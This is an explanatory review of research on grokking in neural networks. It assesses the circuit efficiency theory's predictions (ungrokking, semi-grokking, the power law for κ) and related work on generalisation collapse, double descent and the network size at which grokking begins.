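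The weight-norm account may also be less neutral on ungrokking than Shah suggested. If circuit efficiency is right, a network that has gone back to memorising should have a smaller weight norm than it had with the rule, because storing a few hundred answers requires less norm. In the weight-norm account, falling norms bring generalisation, so a network that still fits its training data but generalises worse after its norm has fallen would be hard to explain. Supporters could answer that the best norm changes with the data, but they would have to show why.

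Shah also objected to the idea behind the question. He argued that people with limited time to think work with partial hypotheses that make predictions about only a few questions. The reader replied that a theory of grokking should lose some credit if it makes no predictions about a related phenomenon, unless its supporters are still working out the details. Shah said that this was what he had meant, and that the question was useful to ask.

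Where rival theories make no prediction, the probability of the result if the theory is false has to be estimated from general knowledge. Someone familiar with catastrophic forgetting might give a relapse an even chance, a sharp change an even chance if there is a relapse, and overlapping curves for different λ a 40% chance if there are both. The product is 0.1. If the theory gives the whole result a probability of 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 8, which raises a 20% belief in the theory to about 67%, whereas the efficiency test raised it only to about 24%.

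However, the overlapping curves could arise without two circuits. If training ends at the smallest weights that fit the data, λ should have little effect on the outcome, because it multiplies the penalty on every solution by the same factor. The curves are good evidence that weight decay selects solutions by their norm, but weaker evidence that a network contains one memorising and one generalising mechanism with nothing in between.

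### Tests by other researchers

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the ungrokking experiment, although it would take little computation. The closest studies trained networks from scratch. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), networks learning modular addition memorised without generalising when they had less than a critical amount of data. At that amount, they fitted the training sums within 500 steps and generalised after about 3,500. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) used a set-up like that of Varma and colleagues and found that the critical amount falls as networks get larger.

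These results are consistent with a threshold but are a weaker test of it than ungrokking. As in the earlier runs from random weights, the networks may just have needed more training time, but lack of time can hardly explain why a network loses a rule it has already learned.

Varma and colleagues admit that their theory does not explain grokking without weight decay, which they regard as its biggest limitation. They suspect that some other pressure, perhaps a tendency of gradient descent itself, favours the same circuits. In the 2024 interview, Filan pointed out that ungrokking should then occur in these cases too. Another test would therefore be to take a network that had grokked without weight decay, continue training it on subsets of various sizes, and look for a size below which it stops generalising. Varma agreed that the theory predicts this, but cautioned that dataset size may not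 be the right thing to vary for every kind of efficiency.

It is a good prediction because it was made public before anyone had reported a result, and because the suspected pressure might not exist. No one appears to have tested it. A proper test would now need a control group of networks that keep all their data, since researchers have found that networks trained without weight decay can lose accuracy even when no data are removed.

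### Relapses on unchanged data

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a network on 1,000 handwritten digits, much as in *Omnigrok* but without weight decay and for ten million steps. Accuracy on new digits began to climb after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around a million. It then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect and the weight norm kept growing. They call this fall anti-grokking. With a little weight decay, accuracy on new digits dropped slightly from its peak and then stayed close to it.

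They present the collapse as a new discovery, but *Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2025) had described a milder version some months earlier. In that paper, a shallow network's accuracy on new digits peaked after grokking and then gradually declined.

A follow-up by Prakash and Martin (2026), *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, adds a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy averaged 97% in the grokking phase and 68% in the phase after it. The abstract overstates the result by describing a collapse "back to chance", since both networks stayed far above chance.

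Prakash and Martin say that the circuit efficiency theory doesn't predict anti-grokking, because it depends on weight decay. This is right for the digits, so the collapse there doesn't refute the theory, but it does count against the proposed extension. If some hidden pressure has the same effect as weight decay and leads a network to a general solution, it should also keep the network there. Prakash and Martin don't report how much weight decay the addition run used, and a collapse with weight decay and plenty of data would be a real problem for the theory.

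The collapse also weakens Shah's case against random walks. His evidence was that his team's networks did not lose generalisation while the data stayed the same, but the team used weight decay. A network that wandered into a good region and later out of it would produce much the same curve as the digits run. The random walk theory could still be wrong, because the weights in that run grew steadily, which suggests drift in one direction more than aimless wandering.

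Anti-grokking and ungrokking also look different inside the network. When a network ungroks, the rule's share of the logits shrinks. In Prakash and Martin's collapsed addition network, the rule's cosine patterns were still in the logits and were far stronger in absolute terms than at the peak. The damage showed in the weights that encode the numbers, where the same patterns no longer stood out from the background. So the rule appears to have survived while something else interfered.

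*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result with Muon, a newer optimiser. All nine configurations grokked addition modulo 113 and later lost generalisation, though the underlying circuits were still intact and masked by other components. Four out of five networks trained with AdamW for comparison also fell below the study's threshold, with accuracy as low as 28%.

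AdamW normally includes weight decay, so those four runs may be harder to reconcile with the circuit efficiency theory than the digits are. Varma and colleagues had seen a hint of a similar problem in one very long run, where the test loss rose again well after the network had generalised, and they did not know why.

A related loss occurs in small language models. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained models with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether they continued prompts such as "Sue cried because" with "she" or "he". One model chose correctly 94% of the time by step 925 but almost never by step 3,500, although the mixture of text had not changed. Models of the same kind trained on simple children's stories, where "she" follows a girl's name much more often, kept choosing correctly in all nine runs.

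Li and Sreedhar then replaced "she" with "he" after girls' names in the stories. Replacing every such "she" destroyed the rule in all three runs, but an edit that left the evidence roughly balanced did not. They had registered their predictions before reading the data, which few others in this field have done.

In their experiments, as in ungrokking, whether the rule survives depends on the amount of data supporting it, and they too cannot predict where the boundary lies. But the rule is replaced by a simple preference for the more common word "he", not by memorised answers. The edited stories also contain evidence against the rule, whereas an ungrokking experiment only removes evidence for it.

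Adding supporting examples to the web text did not preserve the rule, even when they were three times as dense as in the children's stories. For arithmetic, however, the circuit efficiency theory implies that an ungrokked network should relearn the rule after a delay if the missing sums are restored to its training data, because the rule would again be more efficient than storing the answers.

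## Semi-grokking: delayed but partial generalisation

Near D_crit, the critical dataset size in the circuit efficiency theory, the memorising circuit and the circuit that computes the rule are about equally efficient, so weight decay does not strongly favour either. Varma and colleagues saw two possible outcomes for a network trained from scratch on that much data. It might still end up with one circuit, perhaps depending on its random initialisation, and would then either grok or not. Or it might keep both circuits. It would then fit its training data early and improve on new data much later, as in grokking, but reach only middling test accuracy because the memorising circuit would still outweigh the other on some sums. They named this second outcome semi-grokking, and as far as they knew, nobody had reported it before.

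The theory implies that ungrokking will happen, but semi-grokking is only one of the outcomes it allows near D_crit. The expected outcome there depends on how fast a circuit's parameter norm rises as the circuit gets stronger.

### When weight decay favours a mixture

Suppose a circuit needs a weight norm of P to give the correct answer a logit of 1. Varma and colleagues assume that its logit then grows as a fixed power of its norm, which they write κ. They took the idea from a simple network with κ layers of ReLU units, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. A logit of w therefore needs a norm of P × w^(1/κ). The weight decay penalty depends on the square of the norm, so

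penalty = (λ/2) × P² × w^(2/κ).

Both circuits give the same answers on the training sums, so the cross-entropy loss there depends only on the total of their logits. Weight decay determines how that total divides between them. For example, suppose two equally efficient circuits have P = 1 and their logits total 10. Ignoring the factor λ/2, one circuit producing the whole logit has a penalty of 46 if κ is 1.2, and splitting the logit equally between the two lowers the penalty to 29. If κ is 3, the same split raises the penalty from 4.6 to 5.8.

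The change comes at κ = 2, where the penalty is proportional to w. Below 2, each extra unit of logit adds more to the penalty than the last, so the best solution spreads the total over both circuits. Above 2, each extra unit adds less than the last, so the best solution puts everything into the more efficient circuit. When Varma explained this on AXRP, Filan compared it to investing with diminishing or increasing returns.

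In the mixed case, the best division is the one at which an extra unit of logit would cost the same from either circuit. Setting the two costs equal gives

w proportional to P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)).

For κ = 1.2, the value in the simulation with two lookup tables, the exponent is −2.4/0.8 = −3. Equally efficient circuits split the total logit evenly, while a generalising circuit that needs half the norm of the memorising circuit produces 2³ = 8 times its logit. If the total is 9, the generalising circuit produces 8 and the memorising circuit 1. The penalty is then 36, compared with 39 if the generalising circuit produced all 9, so the less efficient circuit keeps a small share.

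A mixture gives middling accuracy only if the rule's confidence also varies from sum to sum. If it varies by 20% in either direction and κ = 1.2, the norms the two circuits need must match to within about 7%. In the earlier invented example, where D_crit is 750 sums, only training sets of about 650 to 850 sums meet this condition.

The theory does not fix κ. If a network could strengthen a circuit only by enlarging all its weights in proportion, we would expect a high κ and no mixtures at all, because in a one-layer transformer the two numbers pass through at least four sets of weights before they affect the logits. But a network can also build a second copy of the circuit, which Varma said on AXRP can take less parameter norm if there is room for one. The best division would then depend on how many copies of each circuit fit, which the theory does not cover.

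### The search

Varma and colleagues expected semi-grokking to be hard to find. Generalisation takes longer with smaller training sets, and D_crit is far below the smallest training set on which anyone had demonstrated grokking. D_crit also varies with the random initialisation. They therefore used training sets somewhat larger than their D_crit estimate of 500 to 1,000 sums, and relied partly on chance. In a few runs, the rule should be unusually inefficient or memorising unusually efficient, so that the two are closely matched.

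They trained ten networks on addition modulo 113 at each of 20 dataset sizes, evenly spaced from 1,500 to 2,050 sums, or 12 to 16% of the full addition table. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking when training ended. In their example run, test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted its training data and ended at 83%.

Many other runs plateaued at middling test accuracy, some more than once, before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues closely examined one such run, trained on 1,532 sums, which they describe as cherry-picked. Its test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million steps and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the weight norm suddenly dropped and test accuracy rose to 100%. Nanda and colleagues' networks, trained on 3,830 sums, had needed only around 10,000 steps to generalise.

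Nanda and colleagues' networks had not generalised after 40,000 steps on 20% of the table. They would probably have done so with longer training, since a network trained on 12% of the table can generalise after 18 million steps.

Varma and colleagues suspect that each jump in accuracy comes from a new generalising circuit, more efficient than the previous ones but slower to learn. The first such circuit may only match the memorising circuit's efficiency, which produces a plateau until a more efficient one shifts the network further towards generalisation. The sudden drop in norm is consistent with this explanation.

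The researchers guess that with longer training many of the semi-grokked networks would have grokked fully, and many of those that never generalised would have done so at least partly. This weakens the result, because the prediction was about networks at convergence, after training has settled. If the six semi-grokked networks would have improved further, they were on the same kind of plateau as the others, and training ended too soon. The theory can still describe a plateau as a balance between the circuits a network has found so far. But the κ analysis is about the best possible combination of circuits, which a network has not reached if it later finds a better one.

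The 83% run's test accuracy also spiked several times before settling, which Varma and colleagues left for future work. In later answers about their work, Shah wrote that the spikes were probably caused by a bug in the graphing code. The run's training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. Shah had no specific hypothesis about the fluctuations, but suggested that noise in training might make the network switch between two circuits of similar efficiency.

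The source of such noise is unclear, because every step used the whole training set, but one candidate is rounding error. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* reports the effect of running the same training on four processor threads instead of one, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers. This changed whether a network grokked for 49 of 300 random starts, although the number that grokked rose only from 74 to 81. If semi-grokking is as sensitive to rounding error, repeating the 200 runs on another computer might produce a similar number of cases from different random starts.

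### What 200 runs can show

A search is a reasonable way to show that an effect can occur, and Varma and colleagues plotted the test accuracy of all 200 runs, not just the successes. They claim only that the results support their initial idea that semi-grokking may be possible. Six cases in 200 runs is a rate of 3%, and the true rate under these settings is plausibly about 1 to 6%.

The six of 200 networks that ended at middling accuracy may still have been improving when training stopped. Many networks paused for millions of steps on the way from near zero to 100%. If a typical run spent 3% of its time at middling accuracy, about six in 200 would be there whenever training stopped. Continuing the six runs for several times as long would be a better test of whether they had settled than starting 200 new ones.

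A failed search would have been only weak evidence against the theory, because Varma and colleagues say that it does not strictly imply semi-grokking. If all 200 networks had ended near 0% or 100% test accuracy, they could have concluded that κ is above 2, or that the required balance is too precise to achieve in practice.

The successful prediction is still some evidence for the circuit efficiency theory, because rival theories gave less reason to expect semi-grokking. Varma and colleagues argue that the theory of slow representation learning does not explain it, since that theory predicts that a network generalises perfectly once it has enough data to determine the right arrangement of the numbers. Shah thought that neither this theory nor the slingshot theory made a prediction about semi-grokking, and that a strong version of the weight-norm account would rule it out. As a rough judgement,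 the probability of finding semi-grokking is 0.4 if the circuit efficiency theory is true and 0.2 if it is false. Finding it then raises a 20% belief in the theory to about 33%, while not finding it would lower the belief only to about 16%. Finding ungrokking raised the same 20% belief to about 67%.

If plateaus had been just as common when the network trained on half the table, where the rule is far more efficient than memorising, evenly matched circuits would have been a very unlikely cause. A weight norm that rose as the network left its plateau would also have been hard to reconcile with this explanation.

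The answers a semi-grokked network gets wrong could provide another test. In the theory, the rule covers the whole table, but stored answers outweigh it on some sums. The correct answer should therefore usually have one of the highest logits even when the network gets the sum wrong. Quintin Pope's rival account, in which small circuits merge step by step into more general ones, suggests that a network on a plateau has rules for only part of the table. On the remaining sums, the correct answer should rank no higher than the others. Shah thinks semi-grokking would be hard to explain with Pope's account, but a series of plateaus at rising accuracy looks at least superficially like what Pope described.

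Varma and colleagues do not report such a test. They split the logits of semi-grokked networks into cosine patterns and a remainder, but the method worked badly on these networks. The remainder is supposed to represent memorisation, and a circuit that had memorised the training sums should favour their correct answers. Instead, the remainder gave those answers large negative logits.

Ungrokking may be better evidence that the two circuits can coexist. In those experiments, the balance between the cosine part and the remainder shifted gradually as the subset grew. A κ below 2 implies this gradual shift, while a κ above 2 implies a jump from one circuit to the other. Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking only on modular addition, but they regard ungrokking on their other nine tasks as some support for expecting semi-grokking on those tasks too.

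### Middling averages and middling networks

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* also reports semi-grokking in separate experiments on addition modulo 113. A network with internal vectors of 64 numbers had middling test accuracy when trained on 2,000 to 3,000 sums. Networks of other sizes also had middling accuracy across a range of training set sizes about 1,000 sums wide. Semi-grokking therefore seems much more common than the 6 cases in 200 runs suggested.

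However, each accuracy is an average over 11 random starts, so the width of the band is weak evidence of how often individual networks stop halfway. If six networks reached 100% and five stayed near zero, the average would be about 55% even though none had semi-grokked. The paper does show one run with several plateaus in test accuracy, from a narrower network trained on 3,000 sums, so the effect is not purely a product of averaging.

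*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* trained much smaller networks on tasks that included computing the remainder of ab + cd after division by 10, with 10,000 possible inputs. As the share of inputs used for training increased, individual runs went from chance to near-perfect accuracy with little in between. At 2,000 training examples, four of ten networks grokked, so the average accuracy of all ten would have looked like partial generalisation.

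These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Varma and colleagues. They seem to show the all-or-nothing change that the theory implies when κ is above 2, but the runs lasted at most 1,500 passes through the training data, and a network that needed millions of passes to reach a plateau would have counted as a failure to generalise. The tasks and the training method also differed between the two sets of experiments.

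### The power law that failed

Measuring κ could have allowed Varma and colleagues to predict semi-grokking, rather than only show that their theory allows it. If logits grow as a fixed power of the norm, doubling the norm multiplies the logit by 2^κ, which is 2.3 for κ = 1.2 and 8 for κ = 3. They could have estimated κ from their sets of networks that differed only in the strength of weight decay, and therefore in norm. If κ was consistently below 2, they would have had to expect mixtures near D_crit before they began the search, and if it was above 2, they would have had to expect none.

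No consistent value emerged. Shah said in an online discussion of the paper that the team had at first expected real circuits to follow a power law, but nearly every measurement seemed to contradict it, including the plots of norm and logit from the efficiency test. He had learned not to make quantitative predictions from the theory yet, because those the team tried "fell pretty flat", though the power law is the only one he described. He still considered the question unsettled because he had doubts about using networks trained on random answers.

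The paper's abstract lists four novel predictions, all confirmed, but a fair count of the theory's predictions must also include the ones that failed. Someone who read only the abstract would overrate the theory's record. This is a minor criticism, because the paper presents its model as a simplification and does not claim that it matches real networks in detail.

The ungrokking runs also show a problem with the power law. Between subsets of 390 and 1,494 sums, the ratio of the cosine part to the remainder rose about a millionfold. Suppose the norm needed for memorising doubled over that range, as it would in the invented example with a fixed cost per sum. With κ = 1.2, the ratio should have risen only eightfold. A millionfold rise requires an exponent of about 20, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, and therefore a κ of about 1.8. The imperfect split of the logits may account for much of the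 discrepancy, but a theorist who could choose κ after seeing the results could fit a very wide range of them.

A weaker form of the argument for mixtures holds without an exact power law. It requires only that each extra unit of logit adds more squared norm as a circuit grows stronger. One could check this by plotting squared norm against logit for networks with the same random start and training data. If the curve bends upwards, both circuits should persist near D_crit. Varma and colleagues do not report this check, although the runs from their efficiency test could supply the data.

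Without the power law, the meaning of "equally efficient" is also less clear. If both circuits follow the same power, whichever needs less norm for a logit of 1 also needs less for a logit of 20. Otherwise, the memorising circuit might need less norm for small logits and the circuit that learned the rule might need less for large ones. D_crit would then depend on the size of the logits, and therefore on λ. The ungrokking results suggest that any such effect is small on modular addition, but it could be one reason why the curves for different λ did not overlap on some of the other tasks.

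### A gap that should never quite close

In the 2024 interview with Filan, Varma described another prediction, which he had thought of a few days earlier. If κ is small enough, a network should keep some memorisation even after grokking with plenty of data. It should therefore keep performing slightly better on training data than on test data, however long it trains.

This follows from the same formula as semi-grokking. Suppose κ is 1.2 and memorising needs three times the norm of the rule. The rule then gets 3³ = 27 times the logit, say 13.5 against 0.5. On a training sum, both logits go to the correct answer, for a total of 14. On a test sum, the correct answer gets only the rule's 13.5, and the memorising circuit adds its 0.5 to a wrong answer. The network gets both sums right, so the gap would not show up in accuracy, but its loss is about 1.7 times as high on the test sum. With κ above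 2, the memorising circuit would vanish, and so would the gap.

Varma said that a small gap does exist, but cited no measurement. This is weak support, because networks usually do a little better on their training data and nearly every theory would predict that. One of the team's own grokking runs may even be evidence against the prediction, because the memorising circuit's logit for the correct answer was close to zero from about step 4,000. However, the method tends to underestimate that circuit, so it could have missed a small remnant.

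A more demanding version, which Varma also proposed, would calculate the gap at any dataset size from the two circuits' measured efficiencies. If the squared norm needed to memorise is proportional to the number of training sums, and κ is 1.2, doubling the training set should cut the memorising circuit's logit, relative to the rule's, to about 35% of its earlier value. An experimenter could fit κ at one dataset size and test the formula at others, where it might easily fail. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and the problem with the power law suggests the test would first need a better formula for how logits grow with norm.

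## Grokking as networks get larger

As a network grows, its error on new data usually falls at first, because a very small network can't capture the pattern in its training data. The error then rises once the network is large enough to fit the noise too. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that the error can fall again in still larger networks, and named this double descent. The peak usually comes near the size at which a network can only just fit all its training examples. Error can also fall, rise and fall again while a single network trains, especially if some training labels are wrong. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three networks on small photographs, 30% of them deliberately mislabeled. In the largest network, test loss rose between about the 100th and the 7,000th pass through the data and then fell again.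 In the two smaller networks, it didn't fall a second time, even after a million passes.

The second fall in error resembles grokking, and two teams used the resemblance to work out how networks of different sizes should behave.

### Patterns learned at different speeds

Davies, Langosco and Krueger argue in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) that grokking and double descent over training time have the same cause. They describe a network as a collection of patterns, or ways of classifying examples. A network first learns heuristics, which also work on new data. Soon afterwards it learns overfitting patterns, which work only on the training examples. Slow patterns that generalise well come last, and training eventually favours them.

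In their mathematical model, the probability that pattern i gets a training example right rises with time t along an S-shaped curve:

q_i(t) = m_i ÷ (1 + e^(−s_i(t − b_i))),

where m_i is the highest value the probability can reach, s_i is the learning speed and b_i is the time at which the curve is halfway up. Training accuracy is the probability that at least one pattern succeeds, so two patterns that each succeed half the time give 75%. For test accuracy, each pattern also has a number for how well it generalises. Suppose that late in training an overfitting pattern that never generalises and a slow pattern that always does both get every training example right. The model averages them, which gives a test accuracy of only 50%. It reaches 100% only with the further assumption that training prefers the slow pattern.

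With a good heuristic, the model's test accuracy rises early, dips and recovers, as in double descent. With a poor heuristic and a perfect slow pattern, the model produces grokking. But the model has three patterns with four adjustable numbers each and could fit many other curves, so fitting these two is little evidence that it is right.

Davies and colleagues did find a heuristic in modular division, that zero divided by anything is zero. Modulo 97, this rule gives the correct answer for 96 entries, about 1% of the table, so it briefly raises test accuracy from about 1% to 2%. Accuracy on the other entries then falls below chance. Each nonzero answer occurs only once in any row or column, so an answer memorised for one entry must be wrong for the rest of that row and column. The small rise in test accuracy was already visible in Power and colleagues' curves, though they had not commented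 on it.

### Replacing training time with size

The prediction about larger networks comes from a second claim, that patterns develop with network size much as they do with training time. Researchers had already found double descent with increases in either one. If grokking is the same phenomenon, it should also appear with both. Among networks trained for the same length of time, training accuracy should become near perfect at one size, and test accuracy should do so only at a larger size. Davies and colleagues call this model-wise grokking.

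They trained two-layer transformers on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. They varied the networks' size by changing the embedding dimension, the length of the list of numbers that represents each symbol (128 in their standard network). As the networks grew, test loss fell at first, rose rapidly around the size at which they could fit the training data, and then fell again. Networks had to be larger to reach good test accuracy than to reach good training accuracy. They present this as the first demonstration of model-wise grokking. Each point on their curve is one network and they smoothed the curve, so it is hard to tell how much the random starting weights affect the results.

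The prediction may have come before the result, but no public record establishes this. The abstract of the 2022 workshop version of *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* already reports both the hypothesis and its confirmation. Others were also comparing grokking with double descent around that time, since Liu and colleagues discussed double descent in *Omnigrok* that October.

Almost any theory of grokking would also have made this result likely. Suppose that generalising always takes a hundred times as long as fitting, and that larger networks do both faster. A small network might fit its data at step 10,000 and generalise at step 1,000,000, while a large one fits at step 1,000 and generalises at step 100,000. If training stops at step 400,000, both networks will have fitted their data but only the large one will have generalised. This is model-wise grokking, and it can occur without any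 deeper equivalence between network size and training time.

The experiment could still have failed, because larger networks can store more answers and might have kept memorising. As a rough judgement, the result had a 90% chance of occurring if the theory of Davies and colleagues is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Observing it therefore raises a 20% belief in the theory to about 27%.

The theory doesn't clearly explain why training favours the slow pattern. Weight decay can hardly be the reason in this experiment, because with λ = 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.001 it would shrink a weight by only 0.4% over the whole run. Davies and colleagues also note that in work on double descent, weight decay can keep a network from learning slow features, whereas in grokking it speeds up generalisation. They speculate that in grokking it mainly hinders memorising. That may be right, but a theory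 that treats the two phenomena as one should explain why weight decay has opposite effects in them.

Later evidence on the shared cause is mixed. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) tracked a network's internal representation separately from the readout that turns it into answers. When the network grokked arithmetic, the representation improved gradually from early in training but more slowly than the readout, which fits the idea of different learning speeds. But when a network with oversized starting weights grokked handwritten digits, the representation got worse early in training, so the late improvement looked like a recovery from damage. Kubo and colleagues argue that differences in learning speed can't explain why a network does well on new data while it still fits wrong labels perfectly, as their largest network did.

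### Four regimes

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (February 2024), Yufei Huang and colleagues extended the theory of competing memorising and generalising circuits to networks of different sizes. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and varied the hidden size, the length of the network's internal vectors.

Huang and colleagues first measured how many training sums a network needs for near-perfect test accuracy, and how many sums with random answers it can memorise. The first number fell from about 4,000 at a hidden size of 32 to about 3,000 at 64. They call it the critical dataset size, although it is well above the D_crit that Varma and colleagues estimated from circuit efficiency. The second number rose with network size. The two curves therefore cross, and together they divide the possible combinations of network size and dataset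 size into four regimes.

| Regime | Where it occurs | What the network does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More data than the network can memorise | Memorises part of the data, then generalises partly | Hidden size 8, 3,000 sums |
| Ungrokking | Data fit in memory but fall short of the critical size | Memorises only | Hidden size 32, 2,600 sums |
| Semi-grokking | Data close to the critical size | Generalises late and partly | Hidden size 32, 3,000 sums |
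| Grokking | Data fit in memory and exceed the critical size | Memorises, then generalises fully | Hidden size 64, 3,000 sums |

Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" for a range of sizes in which networks trained from scratch never generalise, whereas Varma and colleagues used it for a network that had generalised and then stopped doing so.

The earlier theory did not cover the progression regime. A network too small to store every sum can lower its training loss further only by learning some of the rule. Training and test accuracy therefore rise together, and the weight norm grows, whereas in grokking it falls. Some networks with a hidden size of 8 never went through this second stage, depending on their random initialization.

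### When double descent should appear

Huang and colleagues derived two predictions from the crossing curves. With less data than at the point where the curves cross, networks should pass through progression, ungrokking, semi-grokking and grokking as they get larger, so final test accuracy should rise, fall and rise again. With more data, they should go straight from progression to grokking, and accuracy should only rise.

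They tested this with 15 hidden sizes from 4 to 100 and four training sets, using 11 random starts for each combination. With 2,600 sums, average test accuracy rose with size, dropped to zero at hidden sizes of 24 to 40 and then rose again, although no network in the range fully grokked. With 3,000 sums, there was only a dip between 28 and 36. With 4,000 and 5,000, accuracy rose steadily.

The dip's disappearance is more informative than its existence. The usual account of double descent puts the peak in error where a network is just large enough to fit its data, so more data should move the peak to larger networks. The crossing curves instead imply that the peak should vanish above some amount of data.

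However, the experiment that produced the first curve had already covered 21 of the 60 combinations in the later test, with hidden sizes from 32 to 64 and training sets of 2,000 to 4,000 sums. Most of the second rise in accuracy was therefore visible before the prediction, but the behaviour of smaller networks was new.

The order of the work is also less clear than the paper's layout suggests. The February version presents the two measurements, then the four regimes, then the tests of double descent. But according to the abstract of a later, retitled version of *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extensive experiments uncovered the regimes, and the framework was then built on them. The regimes are therefore best counted as accommodation, and only the two claims about double descent as predictions.

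The second prediction was that a harder rule should make double descent more pronounced, because networks would need more data to generalise. Huang and colleagues replaced a + b with (a + b)² and kept the 3,000 training examples. As expected, the dip in test accuracy deepened, reaching zero at a hidden size of 24.

This prediction was more clearly new, but the test has a flaw. Huang and colleagues assume that squaring leaves the difficulty of memorising unchanged, since swapping a and b still gives the same answer. But squares modulo 113 take only 57 different values, so each answer carries about 15% less information and should be easier to store. Easier memorising would also move the crossing to larger datasets and deepen the dip. The experiment therefore supports the idea that two curves cross, but it doesn't show which curve moved.

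### A rule mixed with random facts

Huang and colleagues also trained networks on two tasks at once, mixing 3,000 sums with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions. The subtractions had random answers, so a network could only memorise them. Accuracy on new sums stayed near zero until networks were about 1,570 times larger than those that could learn addition alone. Huang and colleagues compare this to emergent abilities, which are skills that large language models have and smaller ones lack.

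They argue that the random answers force a network to keep memorising, so it learns the rule only when it has far more capacity than the data require. In support of this, they divided one layer into separate parts for the two tasks, and the ability appeared in smaller networks. But doubling the number of random answers hardly changed the size at which it appeared, which is odd if spare capacity is what matters. The framework also didn't predict the factor of 1,570. The theory may explain the result, but the result adds little to the theory's record of predictions.

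### Whether larger networks need less data

When the circuit efficiency paper by Varma and colleagues came out, a reader asked online how its results would change with more parameters. Rohin Shah answered that the team had not investigated this. He mostly expected no major qualitative changes, though D_crit might shift. He also warned that a trend with depth could reverse if one adjusted the learning rate properly.

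That warning seems justified. Huang and colleagues assume that larger networks need less data to generalise, as they had found for addition. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* reports the opposite for film reviews. In tests with hidden sizes from 16 to 256 and 10 to 100% of the reviews used for training, larger networks needed more reviews to reach 80% accuracy. The starting weights in these tests were multiplied by ten to induce grokking, which may work poorly for large networks.

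*Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) found a third pattern on artificial tasks. The critical amount of data stopped depending on width in wide enough networks when starting weights and learning rates were adjusted to the network's width. It did depend on width under standard settings, which the paper attributes to those settings being poorly chosen. The falling curve in the four-regime picture may therefore appear only with particular training methods.

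### The size at which the delay begins

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, ran the most thorough recent test of the network size at which grokking starts. They trained two-layer transformers on half the table for division modulo p, using ten primes from 97 to 139. The smallest networks failed to learn, somewhat larger ones generalised as soon as they fitted the training data, and still larger ones grokked, fitting the training data first and generalising later.

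Lack of memory capacity does not explain the middle group. Song and Ye estimated from random data that their networks store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 5,671 training examples for p = 107, which contain about 38,400 bits, should fit into about 49,000 parameters. Yet a network with about 137,000 parameters generalised without delay in at least one of ten runs.

They propose that grokking occurs when a network memorises faster than it generalises. For each network size, they measured how long a network takes to memorise an equal amount of random data and how long it takes to generalise on division. Small networks generalise faster than they memorise, so they show no grokking delay. As networks get larger, memorising speeds up more than generalising does. The size at which the two times are equal almost perfectly predicted the order in which grokking began across the primes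 (a rank correlation of 0.99), but it overestimated the size at which grokking began by about 48%.

This supports Davies and colleagues' emphasis on learning speeds but fits poorly with their claim that size acts like training time. In these runs, even the smallest networks that fit the data generalised, rather than only overfitting. Huang and colleagues likewise found that model-wise grokking disappears with enough data.

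Song and Ye then fitted formulas to the memorising and generalising times. Memorising time grows as e^(15.5f), where f is the fraction of a network's capacity that the data would fill. Doubling a network's size therefore cuts memorising time about 22-fold when f is 0.4, but by only a third when f is 0.05. Generalising time roughly halves with each doubling. As a result, memorising is faster than generalising only within a band of sizes, which narrows as p increases. According to the formulas, the band disappears at p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), so no network of any size should grok consistently on larger primes.

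In experiments on larger primes, they found five exceptions, at p = 173, 181 and 191. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried had a delay in all ten runs. They chose the 19 sizes for p = 199 before running any of those networks, and only 30 of the 190 runs had a delay. It was easy to guess that delays would become less common as p grew, because half the table then contains more examples, and Power and colleagues had found that plentiful data mostly removes the delay. The prediction was much riskier because it also gave a number for the end point.

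Song and Ye define grokking very loosely, though. A run counts if training accuracy reaches 99% at least one pass through the data before test accuracy reaches 98%, and near the boundary many of the shortest delays were between one and five passes. They also measured training accuracy with dropout on, which makes a network appear to fit its data later than it does. On random data, the measured time to fit was 2 to 14 times shorter with dropout off. If the same holds for division, some of the networks that seemed to generalise at once had memorised first, and the end point at 168 depends partly on how they measured accuracy.

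## Generalising without shrinking weights, and generalisation that reverses

Song and Ye timed how fast networks memorise and generalise, but the timings don't explain why a network that has memorised its data goes on to generalise. The weight-norm account and the circuit efficiency theory both attribute this to weight decay and connect late generalisation with smaller weights. In late 2023 two teams proposed another cause, a change in how the network learns. One team trained networks that generalised late while their weight norm rose. The other proved when the change should occur, and used the proof to design a case in which good test accuracy later collapses.

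### What a rising norm would refute

Under the strong form of the weight-norm account, a network with oversized weights can generalise only by reducing its weight norm. Liu and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which one small network learns to imitate another from 100 examples. With α = 2 and no weight decay, the learner had not generalised after 100,000 steps. A little weight decay made it generalise late, and more made it generalise sooner. With α = 0.5, it generalised quickly regardless of the weight decay.

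The account therefore requires that if a network starts with oversized weights and generalises long after fitting its training data, its weight norm falls in between. Something other than weight decay may cause the fall, as the account has to assume for the molecule run. On arithmetic, the norm usually climbs well above its starting value while the network memorises, so comparing the final norm with the starting one can miss a later fall.

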